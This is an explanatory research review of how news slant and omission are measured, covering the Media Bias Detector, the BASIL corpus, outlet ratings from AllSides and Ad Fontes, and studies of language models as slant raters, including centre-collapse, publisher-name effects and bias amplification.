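Haider and colleagues had three people label each sample independently, then compared how well the system agreed with the labelers to how well the labelers agreed with one another. The two levels of agreement were statistically indistinguishable on every task. The table gives correlations for the lean and tone of articles and Cohen's kappa for the other tasks.

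| Task | Sample | Between people | Between system and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article's lean | 50 articles | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Article's tone | 50 articles | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Report, analysis or opinion | 50 articles | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Article's topic | 512 articles | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Party a sentence mentions | 1,011 sentences | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Sentence's tone | 1,011 sentences | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Article's event | One day's headlines | 0.92 | 0.92 |

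The lean result is good, but it comes from 50 articles that the team chose to cover the full range of lean and tone evenly. Telling a strongly Democratic article from a strongly Republican one is easier than ranking mild ones, so the correlations would probably be lower on ordinary news, for people as well as for GPT-4o. The 95% confidence interval for the model's correlation is also wide, from 0.68 to 0.89. When the team ran the model five times on 50 articles, 35 received the same lean score every time, which shows that the scores are stable but not that they are accurate.

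Haider and colleagues acknowledge that both GPT-4o and its human judges could be biased in ways that agreement between them would not reveal. Withholding the publisher's name may not help much, since Chun and colleagues showed that other models can often identify an outlet from its house style. Trained annotators also review a random sample of outputs every day. According to *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the online tool, they read the model's answer and judge whether it is sound. This catches obvious mistakes, but people who have just read a plausible analysis are more likely to accept its score.

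The paper does not separately validate step 3, the one that bears on omission, and none of its main findings concern missing facts. Two sentences that give the same fact in very different words may fall below the threshold, so a publisher would seem to have omitted something it reported. Direct quotations form a separate class from facts, so a publisher that gave a casualty figure in an official's words could also seem to have omitted it. If the minimum of three also applies to groups of sentences, the system would discard any fact that only one outlet reported, including most of the details that distinguish the three reports of the battle in Samarra.

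### What the Media Bias Detector found

Haider and colleagues' average lean scores put the publishers in nearly the same order as Budak and colleagues' ratings, even though the studies cover different years and Haider's team used a language model while Budak's used people. The agreement is very close (R², the square of the correlation, is 0.98), but it is based on ten outlets at most.

The averages hide differences between topics. The New York Times leaned left on the environment but was close to neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned right on both. The Wall Street Journal was the most neutral publisher overall. Haider and colleagues attribute this partly to its focus on business and the economy, which are less partisan subjects. An outlet's average therefore depends on how much it writes about each topic and how it slants that coverage. If two outlets both average −2 on politics and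 0 on business, but politics is half of one outlet's coverage and a tenth of the other's, their overall averages are −1 and −0.2, even though their political articles lean equally far left. Wang and colleagues report that the Journal leaned more Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights.

In 2024, publishers ran more than four times as many articles on who was winning the presidential race as on all policy topics combined. Breitbart, and to a lesser extent Fox News, gave much more space to immigration policy than left-leaning outlets such as CNN and The Guardian. Budak and colleagues found no such gap on most topics in 2013, but they used fewer topics and studied a year without a national election.

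Publishers wrote more about the party they opposed. Haider and colleagues counted each sentence that mentioned only Republicans as +1, each that mentioned only Democrats as −1, and all others as 0. Left-leaning publishers had higher averages, meaning they focused more on Republicans. This fits Budak and colleagues' finding that outlets show their politics by criticising opponents, but it is weaker evidence, because the count does not separate criticism from praise. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this and add that outlets may also be praising their own side.

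Headlines leaned more Republican than their articles. The gap was widest in business and economic news, where the articles were fairly neutral. In politics, the articles leaned slightly Democratic and the headlines were effectively neutral. Haider and colleagues suggest that editors' framing choices may explain the gap. They think headline length is an unlikely cause, because headline tone matched article tone on average.

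That argument is not conclusive. Headlines were less positive than their articles on cheerful subjects such as sport, and equally or slightly more positive on gloomy ones. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4o scores short texts closer to neutral because they contain less information. The same effect could make the headlines of slightly Democratic political articles score as neutral. It cannot explain the business headlines, which scored further from neutral than their articles, so at least part of the gap is probably real.

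Haider and colleagues list several limits of their system, which covers prominent national outlets and few local ones. It can miss articles that appear briefly between captures or never reach the top 20, and paywalls and broken links leave further gaps. An event's absence from the data therefore shows only that a publisher did not feature it prominently; the publisher may still have covered it. The team did not compare GPT-4o with models from other companies, and it gives no publisher a bias score because there is no accepted standard of unbiased coverage. Duncan Watts, who leads the laboratory behind the project, told Scheffler (2024) that its aim was "not to adjudicate what is true or even who is more biased".

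### Slant in the choice of facts

Selection also happens within a story, and BASIL, a collection of 300 news articles, was an early attempt to measure it sentence by sentence. For this collection, Fan, White and colleagues (2019), in *In Plain Sight*, chose 100 events from 2010 to 2019 and took one report of each from Fox News, The New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators read the three reports together without knowing which outlet had published which. They marked two kinds of bias:

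- *Lexical bias* lies in the wording. In a Fox News report that Democratic candidates "wasted no time" in demanding the release of an investigator's report, the annotators marked that phrase. An editor could replace it without changing the facts.
- *Informational bias* lies in the choice of content. It consists of tangential, speculative or background material that sways opinion about a person or party. The same Fox report mentioned that candidates used their petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. This would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests opportunism.

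Informational bias accounted for 1,249 of the 1,727 marked passages (72%), and its share was similar at all three outlets. A tool that only replaced loaded words would therefore leave most of the marked bias in place. Nearly half of the informational bias was inside quotations, where a reporter can let someone else make the point. Lexical bias was concentrated near the start of articles, but informational bias appeared throughout, so a classifier or human rater given only the opening paragraphs would miss much of it.

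Annotators often disagreed at first. The overlap between the passages that two annotators marked, measured as an F1 score, was only 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. They settled their differences through discussion to produce the final labels. Some had marked policies they disliked as negative bias. When they disagreed about whether a detail was relevant, they checked the other two outlets' reports and usually treated it as relevant if either had included it. This rule is sensible but depends on the three outlets chosen. A detail that all three left out could not affect the labels, and an important fact that only one outlet reported could look like bias.

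*Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) describes informational bias as selectively including or omitting information, but BASIL captures omission only indirectly because its annotators can mark only text that appears in an article. If Fox News leaves out a fact that the Times reports, annotators have nothing to highlight in the Fox article.

The annotators also ranked the three reports of each event from liberal to conservative. In 83 of the 100 events, the ranking did not contradict the outlets' expected order. This supports using outlet ratings to predict which of several reports on the same event will lean further left. The ratings are much worse at predicting the position of a single article. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) reports that 50 of the Fox News articles and 10 of the Huffington Post articles in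 BASIL are labeled "right", so a label based on the outlet would be wrong for half of the Fox articles. A classifier trained on the article labels could still benefit from detecting the source, since a Fox article is five times as likely as a Huffington Post article to be labeled "right". The study dismisses this concern too readily, on the grounds that every outlet has both biased and unbiased articles.

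Classifiers detect informational bias poorly. Fan and colleagues trained BERT on individual sentences, and it reached an F1 of 43 out of 100. More than half of the sentences it flagged had not been labeled as informational bias. A simple rule that picked the four sentences in each article that were least like the rest scored 26. Sentences with informational bias are also fairly rare, making up 1,221 of BASIL's 7,977 sentences (about 15%) according to *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020). BERT processed each sentence without the rest of the article or the two competing reports, which the annotators had used to decide difficult cases.

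### Searching for missing facts

Few researchers have tried to detect omission automatically. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* notes that no study had yet focused on identifying omission and commission (the inclusion of particular facts). It describes an earlier system that offers readers articles on different aspects of a topic without showing which aspects each newspaper left out.

In *What's in the News?*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023) proposed looking for commission, omission and the choice of sources together, partly by tracing which passages outlets reuse. They presented this as a concept, with an example of how to display the results.

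Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, compared 8,358 Albanian-language articles that 124 sources published in April 2026, to find people, topics and events that some sources cover repeatedly and others skip. Their software sorted the articles into 3,551 events, of which 1,340 had coverage from more than one source.

Their data have 124 sources and 3,551 events, which make about 440,000 combinations of source and event, and the 8,358 articles can cover at most 2% of them. Nearly every source ignores nearly every event, mostly because the typical source contributed only 23 articles. Silence about one event is therefore not evidence of slant, but covering one side's embarrassments much more often than similar ones on the other side could be, as in Puglisi and Snyder's study. Gaps in the collection also look like omissions. Haider and colleagues warn that very large collections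 miss many articles behind paywalls, which could make a subscription newspaper seem to have ignored stories it covered.

Other recent work uses language models to infer what an article lacks. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) applies this to misinformation. In a sample of 500 English and 500 Chinese news articles, a language model sorted the omissions the system had identified into eight types. One is "comparative omission", leaving out figures that would put a statistic in proportion. CNN's story on rising hate-crime reports would fit this type. Several definitions assume the omission was deliberate, which is rarely possible to tell from an article's text.

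*NewsLens* (2026) generates a progressive and a conservative framing of a news story and builds an "omission map" that lists what each framing lacks and what both lack. For articles about Kashmir, the facts missing from both consistently included independent checks of casualty figures and the long-term prospects for diplomacy. This goes beyond the Media Bias Detector, whose fact groups can only contain statements that some outlet has published. But the facts missing from both framings apparently come from the language model's own judgement of what a complete account would include, which could itself be slanted. The project is also small. It uses articles that the team collected by hand and processes each one in isolation.

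Comparing reports of the same event is the easiest of these approaches to verify, because anyone can read the reports and see whether one leaves out a fact that another includes. Deciding whether that fact belonged in the story still takes someone who knows the subject.

### Which outlet ratings can register omission

AllSides' editorial panels are in the best position to notice selection bias because they examine home pages and headlines and can look back six months. But they have no systematic list of events to check coverage against, so they depend on reviewers remembering what else was in the news. Drawing reviewers from the left, centre and right helps because each is likely to notice different gaps.

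The company's blind surveys are much weaker in this respect, because respondents cannot tell from the sample they see what the outlet chose not to publish. A small sample could show an imbalance in the stories it contains, but only unreliably. If a respondent sees seven articles, each about an event that damaged one of two parties, there is a one in eight chance that at least six will be about damage to the same party, even if the outlet is perfectly balanced.

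Ad Fontes Media tells its raters to look for "bias by omission" and expects them to get better at it with experience. Its article scores are therefore one of the few sources of labels that take missing facts into account, although they depend on how much each rater knows. The instructions also let raters shift a score slightly because of an article's topic, to the left for climate change or civil rights and to the right for taxes or national security. A plainly written climate report could then receive a left-leaning score before any classifier has processed it.

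Accounting for story choice makes an outlet's rating more accurate, but it can make the article labels copied from that rating less accurate. If a panel correctly rated an outlet Left only because of four stories it skipped, all six articles it published would be wrongly labeled Left.

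## Experiments with language models as slant raters

Many developers now ask a large language model to rate slant instead of training a classifier. The prompt describes the categories, sometimes gives a few labelled examples, and ends with the article. Setting up such a rater doesn't directly involve outlet ratings, but testing it usually does, because researchers compare its answers with AllSides labels. The model may also recognize the outlet and rate the article by the outlet's reputation, even though nobody trained it to do so, because language models have processed large amounts of text about outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

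### Scores against AllSides labels

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models on 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' corpus, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. Each model received an article's title and text and a few fixed examples, and had to answer with one of the three labels.

In a balanced sample, chance agreement is one third whatever mix of answers a model gives, so kappa depends only on accuracy:

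kappa = (accuracy − 1/3) ÷ (2/3)

In the table, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and Grok 4's kappa come from this formula.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
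| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A program that always answered "centre" would score 33.3%. The best model scored about 15 points higher, and Ministral 3 barely matched that baseline. These scores are for models available in late 2025, and later models may do better.

All five commercial models answered "centre" too often, a pattern called centre-collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came first partly because they answered "left" or "right" more often than the other three. Three of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did the same, but less strongly than the commercial models: they too answered "centre" too often. The fourth, Llama 3.1, tended to answer to the right of the labels. The paper calls this a left-wing bias, presumably because a rater on the left would place other texts further right.

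An older model did better on articles from the same corpus. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models the full text of each article without its title or publisher. GPT-3.5 matched 40% of the labels, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year newer than GPT-4o, scored 14 points lower in Kennedy's test. The two teams used different prompts and may have used quite different samples, and neither tested how much these choices mattered. The 14-point gap between the two tests is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to what language models can do.

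Changing only the prompt also moved GPT-4o's score a good deal:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short definitions of left, centre and right | 62% |
| The same definitions, with a list of outlets on each side | 68% |
| Long lists of typical left and right positions, with some outlets | 59% |
| Reworded definitions, addressed to "a political expert" | 57% |
| Explain the answer, then criticise it and answer again | 51% |

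The last prompt told the model that bias is "NOT about the selection of events covered" but about the writing itself. This defines slant more narrowly than AllSides does, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would disagree with any label that reflected an outlet's choice of stories. The instruction did not cause the low score, because the model's first answers, before the criticism, were right only 49% of the time.

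### Whether the models or the labels are at fault

Low agreement can mean that the models misjudge articles, or that the labels describe the outlet and fit its articles badly. There is evidence for both.

People did much better than GPT-4o at rating the slant of short news texts. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues collected 17,166 snippets from AllSides, each a summary or opening paragraph of about 77 words, and labelled each with its publisher's rating. GPT-4o matched between 41% and 45% of these labels. Two trained researchers separately labelled 60 of the snippets. One matched the publisher's rating on 54 (90%) and the other on 49 (82%), and they agreed with each other on 55. Most of these snippets therefore contained signs of slant that people could detect but GPT-4o largely missed.

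This comparison probably flatters the labels. The team chose the 60 snippets by hand, from AllSides roundups whose editors pick articles to show how the sides differ. Suppose that only 48% of the left and right labels in Kennedy's sample fit their articles, as in Solaiman's study, and that every centre label was correct. A perfect judge of content would then score

(48% + 48% + 100%) ÷ 3 = 65%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17 points less than that, so even labels this poor would not fully explain its shortfall. GPT-4o's 62% is harder to interpret, because it could come from a nearly perfect judge of content or from a mediocre one that recognises some of the outlets.

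GPT-4o also agrees better with labels from sources other than AllSides. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) gave it only the titles of articles. It matched 69% of the labels they derived from Ad Fontes Media's article scores, but 50% of AllSides labels. Part of the difference is that the Ad Fontes test was easier, because it left out mild slant by counting an article as liberal or conservative only if its score was beyond 14 on a scale that ends at 42. Still, the Ad Fontes scores come from analysts who read the article. GPT-4o also did as well as human labellers when the Media Bias Detector's team tested it on 50 articles.

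The commercial models in Kennedy's test, apart from DeepSeek, mostly agreed with one another. They could be detecting something real that the labels miss, or they could equally be making the same mistakes, since their developers train them on similar text in similar ways. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 agreed much less, both with the commercial models and with each other, though their accuracy was similar.

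Centre-collapse has the same two possible explanations. Kennedy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety training makes models prefer cautious, centrist answers. Some of the "centre" answers are probably correct, because partisan outlets also publish neutral reports. Both researchers in Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' study chose "centre" more often than it appeared in the publisher ratings, and most of their disagreements with those ratings were by only one step.

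However, a similar tendency appears when people have labelled each text individually, so that outlet ratings cannot be the cause. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as for, against or neither. Human labellers marked 67.5% of the tweets as against. With a neutral prompt, one model put the figure at 27.9% and the other two at 43.9%, and all three overused "neither". Kotte also tried adding safety language to the prompt, describing the model as a mere labelling function, and letting it reason before it answered, but no combination of model and prompt came within 13 points of the human figure. These are small models and tweets on one subject, so the size of the error may not carry over to news. But the result makes it unlikely that bad labels alone explain centre-collapse.

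### Adding and hiding the publisher's name

Haroon and colleagues tested how a language model uses an outlet's name. They used three collections: about 1,000 YouTube videos, with labels that reflect the politics of the Twitter users who shared them; 1,000 articles with Ad Fontes scores; and 1,300 articles from AllSides. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Information given to GPT-4o | YouTube | Ad Fontes | AllSides |
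|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Outlet's name | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Title and name | 64% | 78% | 74% |
| Title, name and 12 labelled examples | 74% | 87% | 87% |

On AllSides articles, GPT-4o scored highest when it was given only the publisher's name. Adding the title lowered its score by 14 points. If the labels described the articles, the title should have helped, or at worst made no difference. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, two much weaker models, scored 82% and 83% from the name alone, far above any score in Kennedy's test of full articles.

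*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) instead treats the labels on its 9,830 articles, which were collected in the same way, as human expert judgements. It says that AllSides staff rate individual articles through several rounds of review. A further check by Haroon and colleagues makes this hard to accept for the older corpus. They searched the AllSides test set for articles whose label differed from the outlet's position on the AllSides bias chart, and found 98 neutral or conservative articles from liberal outlets but no liberal or neutral articles from conservative ones. GPT-4o labelled all 98 correctly when given only the outlet's name.

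It is more likely that the outlet's rating had changed than that editors had judged each of these articles to be unlike its outlet. Haroon and colleagues list the Associated Press among the liberal outlets, but AllSides rated it Center in 2020, when Baly and colleagues published the corpus. Articles that kept the old Center rating would then count as exceptions on the newer chart.

In the other two collections, labels do vary within an outlet, and there the outlet's name could mislead the model. The Ad Fontes test set had 38 neutral or conservative articles from liberal outlets. GPT-4o labelled 58% of them correctly from the title, 38% from the name and 70% from both. The name lowered accuracy more on the 21 YouTube videos that came from conservative channels but had a liberal or neutral label. GPT-4o labelled about 45% of them correctly from the title, but none from the name alone or from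 both. These groups are small, but they contain the cases where an article label is useful, since an outlet rating is wrong for them by definition.

Naming the channel also changed ratings of videos with no obvious politics. GPT-4o's rating of "The yule log Christmas tradition" moved from neutral to conservative when Fox News was named as the publisher. Its rating of a daily headline summary moved to liberal when the channel was identified as Democracy Now!, a progressive news programme. GPT-4o rated a political news video, "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically", neutral without a source and liberal when CNN was named as the source. The effect was weaker for channels about which the model probably had little information, such as those of individual commentators.

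Some of these changes improved measured accuracy. For political news videos, naming the channel raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the liberal class from 54% to 70%. But the study's YouTube labels are based on whether mostly liberals or mostly conservatives shared a video. A yule log video shared mainly by Fox viewers would be labeled "conservative", and a model that relied on the channel's reputation would correctly identify the audience but misjudge the content.

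A model may still take the publisher into account when the name is left out. In Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was not told who published each article, yet a list of which outlets are usually left, centre or right raised its accuracy from 62% to 68%. The list would be most useful to a model that could work out the publisher from the text. It might also have helped by showing what kind of journalism belongs in each category, and a longer prompt in the same experiment also named outlets but did not do as well. The team was wary of its best prompt because the model might be reacting to keywords instead of analysing the article.

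### Swapping the source

A swap test can separate an outlet's reputation from an article's content. The researcher gives the model the same text twice, once under one outlet's name and once under another's, and any consistent change in the rating must come from the name. Telling the model the true publisher cannot fully separate the two, because the publisher's name is real evidence about the article.

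The closest tests change the stated author rather than the outlet. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) told models that a text came from a particular language model or from a person of a given nationality. According to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when told the author was from China. In the most extreme example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no author named to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to side with Beijing. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* interprets this as a reaction to the mismatch between the author and the opinion, not simply as prejudice against Chinese authors.

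The two readings would have different effects on ratings of news articles. If a model marks down some sources, a Fox News label would shift every article's score in the same direction. If it reacts to a mismatch between source and content, an article criticising Republicans might receive an unusual score only when it appears under Fox's name. To tell these apart, a test would need articles of several slants under each outlet's name.

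Newer models do not always respond to source labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. The comments were labelled as written by a human, an AI or a mix of the two, or had no label. People rated the logic of the faulty comments at 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human-written and 2.40 when they had no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments about equally under every label. However, the comments covered politically neutral subjects, and a human-authorship label gives no information about political slant. An outlet name such as Fox News is a strong clue to slant, so these results do not show that a slant rater would ignore it.

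### Rating outlets from memory

Relying on a model's knowledge of outlets makes more sense when the outlet itself is what needs rating. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, built a system around the criteria of Media Bias/Fact Check. It works in two steps:

1. For each outlet, the system asks GPT-3.5 about 16 policy areas, such as abortion, taxes and gun rights. Each prompt includes the rating organisation's definitions of a left and a right position. GPT-3.5 answers with the outlet's leaning and a reason, using only what it learned in training.
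2. A BERT classifier processes these answers and predicts whether Media Bias/Fact Check rates the outlet left, centre or right.

The system matched 93.5% of the ratings for outlets left out of the classifier's training data. The classifier did better with the reasons alone (90.5%) than with the leanings alone (86.9%).

Asking a model about the outlet by name was nearly as good. Llama 3 70B scored 87.4% that way, but only 75.0% when the team gave it summaries of five of the outlet's articles, one at a time, and took a majority vote. GPT-3.5 rose from 63.6% to 73.0% with the summaries. The scores with articles appear to come from only about 100 outlets, so they are only loosely comparable with the name-only scores. Still, the drop for Llama, the strongest model, resembles the one Haroon and colleagues saw when they added titles to outlet names.

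The 93.5% figure probably overstates the system's ability to judge outlets, because Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its verdicts online and GPT-3.5 may have learned them directly. Keeping an outlet out of the classifier's training data does not remove it from GPT-3.5's. Consistent with this explanation, the system did worse on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States. Human raters are least likely to have covered these outlets already, and automatic ratings would be most useful for them.

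### Checking the rater's own politics

A language model may have political leanings of its own. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models the propositions of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The larger models trained to follow instructions mostly scored as left-libertarian, though the pattern was clear only in models that responded reliably to the propositions. A questionnaire score does not show how a model will rate someone else's writing, so it is more useful to check the ratings themselves.

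Wang and colleagues, who designed the Media Bias Detector, found that an article's topic affected GPT-4o's scores because the model tended to link climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. They consider differences between articles on the same event more informative than single scores, because the topic affects all of those articles alike. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' reliability ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates the sites' credibility. The models rated some sites too high and others too low, depending on the sites' political orientation.

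The choice of rater can change the measured slant. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied three raters to about 22,000 Guardian and BBC articles on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, published between 2020 and 2024. DeepSeek-V3 consistently placed the coverage further left than Gemini 1.5 Flash and a BERT classifier, which both rated it closer to the centre. The prompt for DeepSeek and Gemini did not define left, right or centre, so their ratings depended on how each model interpreted the terms. A study that used only one rater could not have separated the slant of the coverage from where that rater places the centre.

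The most thorough check of this kind is *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scored 408,464 episodes from six American stations, broadcast between 2013 and early 2025, from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They split the transcripts into segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o scored the segments of 10,000 episodes, and a cheaper neural network trained on those scores rated the rest.

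Three trained research assistants also scored 250 segments, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with their average at 0.92. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, GPT-4o's agreement with individual assistants was 0.87, compared with 0.88 between the assistants themselves. As in the Media Bias Detector's test, the sample covered the whole range of scores, so the correlation would probably be lower on ordinary news.

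To test whether GPT-4o was repeating memorised material, the team compared segments broadcast before and after October 2023, when its training data ended. GPT-4o agreed with people equally well on both. This is good evidence that it had not memorised particular broadcasts, but it could still have recognised the outlet, because a transcript can contain clues to the station and Fox News had the same reputation before and after that date.

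Dutta and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the same 10,000 episodes with four other models:

| Replacement model | Change compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Scores further from the centre on both sides |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Scores closer to the centre |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Scores closer to the centre, but less so than Gemini |
| Llama 4 Scout | Scores slightly further left |

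The main findings held with every model. Fox News was further to the right than MSNBC was to the left, and MSNBC and CNN moved left after the 2016 election and back towards the centre after 2020, while Fox moved right both times. The team had chosen the models partly because earlier work had found political differences between them. Grok, which reportedly leans conservative, exaggerated slant in both directions rather than shifting scores towards one side. A model's reported politics therefore seem to be a weak guide to how it will rate news.

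Replacing one rater with another cannot reveal an error they all share. Between 2017 and 2020, Fox's average score was 74.9 and MSNBC's was 34.3, which put Fox 24.9 points from the midpoint of 50 and MSNBC 15.7. If every rater placed everything 4.6 points too far to the right, the two stations would really be equally far from the centre, and the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC, which scored about 50, would be slightly to the left. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their human assistants might share a liberal bias with GPT-4o, so agreement between them does not rule out such an error. A constant error would not affect the changes over time, so those findings are more secure than the comparison between Fox and MSNBC.

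A rater can also look accurate overall because its errors cancel out. In another of Kotte's tests, a model called Zephyr labelled tweets as hateful or not. It put the share of hateful tweets at exactly 43.0%, which was the true figure. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others:

(0.43 × 0.684) + (0.57 × 0.239) = 0.294 + 0.136 = 0.43

Mistral, a similar model, missed only 5% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60% of the harmless ones, so it estimated that 75% of the tweets were hateful.

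Slant raters can fail in the same way. Suppose a news feed has 100 left and 100 right articles, and the rater calls 40 of the left ones and 60 of the right ones "centre". It would report 60 left articles and 40 right ones, and an editor might add conservative pieces to a feed that was already balanced. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a rater that made 50 such errors on each side would be equally accurate but would report a balanced feed. Kotte recommends testing a model on a sample of human-labelled texts before using it on a large collection, and counting the errors for each class separately.

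## Experiments on whether models repeat or enlarge bias

A model whose answers lean to one side may have copied the lean from its labels, exaggerated it, or had a lean before it was trained on the labels. Each explanation needs a different measurement.

Take 1,000 articles on immigration. Careful readers would call 400 of them right-leaning, but 600 come from right-rated outlets, so labels copied from the outlets overstate the share by 20 percentage points. A model trained on such labels will also misjudge the share by some amount, which in the simplest case is

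model's error = own lean + multiplier × labels' error

A model with no lean of its own and a multiplier of 1 repeats the labels' 20-point bias. A multiplier above 1 amplifies that bias, so 1.5 would give an error of 30 points. A model with a lean of its own would misjudge the articles even if trained on perfect labels.

Training one model on one dataset gives only one measurement of the model's error. If the labels are off by 20 points and the model is off by 30, the model may have multiplied the labels' error by 1.5, or it may have repeated that error and added a 10-point lean of its own. To tell which happened, researchers have to vary the labels' error and measure how much the model's error changes. They also need readers' judgements to determine how wrong the labels are.

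A classifier can amplify bias without having a political lean of its own. Suppose it can get nothing useful from the 1,000 articles except their topic, and gives each a 60% probability of being right-leaning. If it always picks the more probable label, it labels all 1,000 "right". If a developer averages the probabilities instead, the estimate is 60%, or 600 articles, which matches the training labels. The same model can therefore amplify bias in the labels it shows readers but only repeat it in an aggregate estimate.

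The same logic applies to summaries, with the source article in place of the labels. A summary can keep the article's slant, strengthen it, or add slant that the article did not have.

### Sentiment and perceived slant

In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Upasana Chatterjee compares human labels and model labels on the same 9,830 AllSides articles. The question is how much an article's attitude to a subject, such as Donald Trump, moves the label it receives. The method has four steps:

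1. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, lists the people and subjects in each article and scores the article's sentiment towards each from −1 to +1. A second Llama model links them to AllSides' topic tags, which gives each article a sentiment score for each of its main topics.
2. Each article gets four labels. One comes from AllSides, one from Llama 3.3, one from GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), and one from a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 articles with AllSides labels. Left counts as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2.
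3. Some topics attract both a certain sentiment and a certain label. To remove this influence, one statistical model predicts each article's label from the topics it covers, and another predicts its sentiment scores from the same information. Each prediction comes from a model fitted on other articles.
4. A regression then relates the part of the label that the topics did not predict to the part of the sentiment that they did not predict. The slope is the estimated effect.

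Statisticians call this double machine learning. The sentiment scores are identical in all four runs, so any difference between the results must come from the labels. The table shows the six topics with a statistically significant effect under all four sets of labels. Each figure is the change in the label when sentiment rises by one standard deviation. A change of +1 is a full step to the right, such as from centre to right.

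| Sentiment towards | AllSides labels | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.106 | +0.045 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.050 | +0.028 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.047 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.063 | −0.048 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.057 | −0.038 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.042 | −0.031 |

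A second analysis, limited to the 1,424 articles tagged with Trump, estimates how far the label moves when sentiment rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The effect was +0.316 for Llama, +0.255 for GPT-4o-mini, +0.158 for the fine-tuned version and +0.135 for the AllSides labels. The AllSides estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to +0.270.

Chatterjee writes that models not trained for the task inflated effects two- to threefold. That is roughly right for Trump, where their estimates were 1.9 to 2.5 times those from the AllSides labels across the two analyses. For the other five topics, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.5, and the intervals for the models and AllSides overlap.

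Fine-tuning brought the estimates close to those from the AllSides labels again. It also raised macro-F1 from 50.1 to 72.5, although an appendix gives 69.4 for what seems to be the same setup. Llama scored 54.6, higher than GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning, but it overstated the Trump effect more. A higher macro-F1 therefore does not guarantee that evidence affects a model's ratings in the way it affects the labels.

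### Whether the larger effects are errors

Chatterjee treats the AllSides labels as expert judgements of each article. If they are mostly outlet ratings, as the evidence on Baly and colleagues' corpus suggests, the larger effects may not be errors. An outlet's rating stays the same whether an article praises Trump or attacks him, so labels copied from it should depend only weakly on an article's sentiment.

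With two classes and random label errors, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the noise rate, or share of wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the measured effect is half the true one. A rater that judged every article correctly would then seem to double the effect, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to do for Trump. Noise rates of about 5% to 17% would explain the smaller gaps on the other topics, so noise can explain all the results only if copied labels fit some topics much better than others.

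The other explanation is that untrained models rely too much on tone and treat any favourable article about Trump as right-leaning. Only readers' judgements of the same articles could show which explanation is correct.

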